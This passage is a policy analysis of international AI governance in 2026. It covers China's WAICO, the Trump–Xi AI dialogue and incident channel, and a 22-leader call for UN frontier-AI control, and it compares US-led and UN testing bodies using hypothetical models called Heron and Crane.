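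Arab48's *بقيادة صينية* (2026) reports that the founders include ten African and twelve Asian countries. Some founders, such as Russia, Belarus, Cuba and Venezuela, have long been at odds with Washington. But Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan, Kazakhstan and Serbia, which usually try to keep good relations with both Washington and Beijing, also signed. None of the founders named in the reports belongs to the G7.

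These aims are too broad to show what WAICO would do about a model like Heron. They include safety, but in Xinhua's account the organisation has no testers, no limit on dangerous answers and no power over developers. For now, WAICO competes with an American body more for members than for the same work.

That competition could still matter. A government in Africa or Southeast Asia would have a seat in WAICO from the beginning, while Hassabis offers it none. Such governments can also download Chinese models, which will keep working even if Beijing later tells its labs to stop publishing weights. After the June export controls, some will value that continued access more than a slightly better model.

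China also objects to how Washington chooses its partners. On 16 November a reporter asked Mao Ning, a foreign ministry spokesperson, whether the San Francisco Declaration could affect the coming summit. She said that AI should benefit all humanity and that China opposed dividing countries along ideological lines or forming closed and exclusive groups. The State Department said at Pax Silica's launch that the initiative wasn't meant to isolate any one country. That is hard to reconcile with the promises on smuggling, since China is the main target of American chip controls. Mao's criticism would apply less to a testing body that published its rules and admitted any country that met them.

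### What Trump and Xi have agreed

Trump and Xi, meanwhile, agreed in Beijing in May 2026 that their governments should hold a dialogue on AI. After they met again in Washington in September, the White House announced a channel for communicating about AI incidents, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). The White House also announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on the technology's risks and benefits. The dialogue's next exchange is due by November, according to Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026).

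The summit ended without a formal AI agreement between the two governments, according to *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026), an analysis for the Institute for Security and Technology. The two sides didn't settle on a name for the talks either, since China's own statement called them the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue".

Bessent described larger ambitions in a speech in New York on 10 November. He expected the two countries "to exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*. He also said they had agreed to set up a direct channel for warnings about serious incidents.

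Exchanging testing methods is much less sensitive than exchanging models. For example, American and Chinese testers could tell each other how they detect cheating without revealing their dangerous test questions. Both sides would gain, because a Chinese lab that tests its model badly can cause harm in America too. But this wouldn't let either side check the other's results.

The presidents met in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi said the two countries should strengthen communication and coordination to guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control". The presidents also agreed to draw up an action plan for the overall relationship. The Chinese account mentions neither the incident channel nor shared testing methods. The White House had not published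 its own account when CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* appeared shortly after the summit.

Most of what Washington describes as the outcome of the talks therefore comes from spoken remarks. Bessent told CNBC on 20 November that the presidents had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that no major military operation should start without a person's involvement. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement released after the talks contains this. In November 2024, Xi and President Biden agreed that humans should keep control over any decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments published that commitment. The new understanding covers far more military activity, but without a written text, diplomats on the two sides could easily remember it differently.

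Trump said that he and Xi both saw at least minimal safeguards as a good thing. When a reporter asked what those would be, he replied that they hadn't discussed definitions, according to iDNES.cz's *Americký prezident Donald Trump se svým čínským protějškem Si Ťin-pchingem hovořil*. At the same summit he opposed "any form of globalist regulation". Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) presents the two leaders' approaches as opposites. Xi's position commits him to little, however, because he can call for human control without letting any foreigner check whether Chinese labs maintain it.

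The incident channel was not yet operating in mid-November, according to a Reuters report that VOA summarises. Sources told Reuters that communication had relied mostly on direct contact between senior officials. No announcement since then shows that the channel has opened. The governments also haven't publicly defined a serious incident, or said which offices would take the calls or how quickly they would have to pass on a warning.

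Those details matter because a line is useful only if someone answers it. When the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. Regular exchanges about small incidents would give officials some practice before a large one occurs. The officials might begin with a case that embarrasses neither government, such as criminals using an open-weight model against banks in both countries.

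Trump and Xi expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December. The current truce depends heavily on their personal relationship. Democrats won both houses of Congress on 3 November, and Guo Shan of the consultancy Hutong Research told CNA that Trump now has less room to deliver what he has promised. A channel with named offices and written procedures would be more likely to continue after Trump leaves office.

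### What 22 leaders asked the UN to consider

Many governments do not want to choose between Washington and Beijing, or to leave AI to the two of them. President Alexander Stubb of Finland and Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre of Norway launched "A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models" on 21 September 2026, as world leaders gathered at the UN in New York. Hindustan Times (2026) reports that 22 leaders support it, including those of Germany, Canada, Australia, Spain, Singapore, South Africa, Kenya, Türkiye, Kazakhstan and the United Arab Emirates, as well as European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen.

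The leaders want AI companies to adopt transparent safety measures, test their models before release and give independent evaluators enough access to judge the risks. They call this testing mandatory, but their statement is only a political appeal. They also want governments and regional organisations to coordinate common standards and share reports of serious incidents, and countries in every region to have access to trusted evaluation.

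The boldest request is for UN members to explore creating an international institution that would set standards, make verification possible and bring governments together when AI systems crossed agreed capability thresholds. UN Secretary-General António Guterres welcomed the initiative and supported exploring such an institution, which would build on existing mechanisms. His term ends on 31 December 2026, so his successor will decide how hard to push for it.

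The United States, China, Britain and France did not sign the call on frontier AI control that the Dutch government published. Neither did Japan or India, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*. No leading frontier lab has its headquarters in a signatory country, so the signatories can't on their own deliver the mandatory testing they ask for. The EU comes closest to being able to, because its AI Act applies to every developer that sells in Europe.

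France launched the Paris Call seven weeks later, so its absence doesn't mean that it opposes shared testing. Australia, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates signed this statement as well as the American supply-chain declaration, and Kazakhstan signed it after helping to found WAICO. These governments evidently don't see the American, Chinese and UN routes as mutually exclusive, and an American body that made them choose would probably lose some of them.

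### What the UN already has

The UN General Assembly created two AI bodies in August 2025. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 experts who serve in a personal capacity and summarise research on AI's risks and opportunities. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a meeting for governments and others, scheduled for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027.

The panel resembles the UN's climate panel more than a watchdog. Its reports may inform policy but not prescribe it, and its mandate excludes military AI. It has no right to see an unreleased model, so it could describe Heron's dangers only from published evidence. The Assembly approved the panel's members by 117 votes to 2 in February 2026, with the United States voting against.

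That vote shows that a UN majority can create an expert panel over American objections, but the UN may achieve little else without Washington. The Assembly's resolutions generally don't bind governments, let alone companies, so a majority can't make OpenAI hand over a model.

### A UN body compared with a US-led one

The table compares a US-led testing body, where allies would have seats, with the kind of UN institution that the 22 leaders want their colleagues to explore.

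| | US-led body | UN body |
|---|---|---|
| **Legitimacy** | Good among members with a real vote; weak in China and in countries without a seat | Nearly every country has a say, including those that only use AI |
| **Speed** | Potentially months, if Washington wants it | Probably years |
| **Technical access** | Partners already test some unreleased American models; none to unreleased Chinese ones | None now; labs and their governments would have to grant it |
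| **Enforcement** | American market and chips, mostly after new laws | Members' own laws, or a Security Council in which the US and China have vetoes |

Legitimacy matters because a warning only helps if someone acts on it. If an American board announced that Crane could help build a biological weapon, Indonesia might suspect that Washington wanted to protect American companies from a free competitor. CAISI's mandate to ensure US dominance of international standards makes that suspicion easier to understand. The same finding would be harder to dismiss if Brazilian, Kenyan and Chinese scientists had examined the evidence.

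A UN body's broad membership wouldn't guarantee its independence. The United States and China are supposed to pay about 42% of the UN's regular budget between them, and late payments by large members have repeatedly left the organisation short of cash. If the new body drew on that budget, the two countries it most needed to supervise could withhold much of its funding. Fees from developers would avoid this but would bring back the problem of an industry paying for its own watchdog.

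Smaller groups have moved faster than the UN, though not by a wide margin. UN members agreed in September 2024 to set up the panel and the dialogue, and the first dialogue was due 22 months later. China took about a year to go from proposing WAICO to a signed agreement, and Pax Silica took eleven months to go from its launch to the San Francisco Declaration. None of these efforts has yet tested a model, which is much harder than signing a text.

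A US-led body's clearest advantage is technical access. The 22 leaders want governments to meet when a model crosses a capability threshold, but someone has to detect that first. If the threshold were the ability to break into a well-defended company network without help, only Heron's maker and the institutes it gives access to could know before launch that the model had crossed it. A UN body without access would learn of it from a press release or an attack. To do better, it would need a rule requiring developers or their governments to report such results, and the United States would have to accept that rule.

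Enforcement would be weak under either a US-led body or a UN one. Access to the American market is a strong incentive, but it can't stop people from downloading a model, and Congress hasn't yet required models to pass the test. The Security Council can impose sanctions that bind every UN member, but the United States or China could veto any measure against its own labs. A UN standard might have more effect through national law. If the EU, Brazil and Japan each wrote the same test into their rules, Heron's maker would have to take it seriously whatever the Security Council did.

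### Could both operate together?

Civil aviation shows that a US initiative can become a UN institution, and that it can start without a major rival. In 1944 the United States invited other governments to Chicago to agree on rules for civil flight. The conference led to the International Civil Aviation Organization, which became a UN agency in 1947. It writes international standards, while national authorities certify the aircraft. The Soviet Union stayed away from the conference and didn't join until 1970, but the organisation worked without it. However, governments could keep Soviet airliners out of their airspace, and they can't keep out Crane's weights in the same way.

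An AI version could leave the testing to national institutes, with a US-led group coordinating the allies' institutes. The UN body would agree on thresholds that every country could read, collect reports and call governments together. When CAISI found that Heron had crossed the cyber threshold, the United States would report the result and what it had done about it. It wouldn't have to hand over the test questions or explain how Heron broke in. China would do the same for Crane after its own tests.

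Either government could lie, but other countries could check some Chinese reports. If Beijing reported that Crane was below the threshold and then allowed its maker to publish the weights, testers in London, Singapore or Nairobi could run the model themselves. Heron stays on its maker's servers, so an American report would be harder for outsiders to verify. Washington would have to let at least some foreign institutes examine its models if it wanted the rest of the world to believe its reports. This is one reason the same-day access that allies want would also matter to countries outside the alliance.

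The arrangement would also need a direct line between Washington and Beijing, because a UN meeting takes days to arrange and an AI agent can spread through a network in minutes. The UN body could receive the report afterwards, so that other affected countries learn what happened.

It wouldn't be enough for a slowdown in AI development. The US and Chinese governments control most of the relevant chips and labs, so they would have to negotiate a slowdown themselves and let someone verify it. Other countries could supply inspectors whom both sides trusted, as neutral states have done in some arms control agreements. Neither Trump nor Xi has publicly proposed anything like this.

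Britain may try to bring the different efforts together. Burnham said in September that he wanted to broker a global AI agreement during Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. The G20 has far fewer members than the UN, so negotiators could work out a common reporting rule there before taking it to the General Assembly. Trump's objection to "globalist" rules would still be an obstacle, although Washington would give up less by agreeing to report dangerous results than by letting foreigners approve American models.
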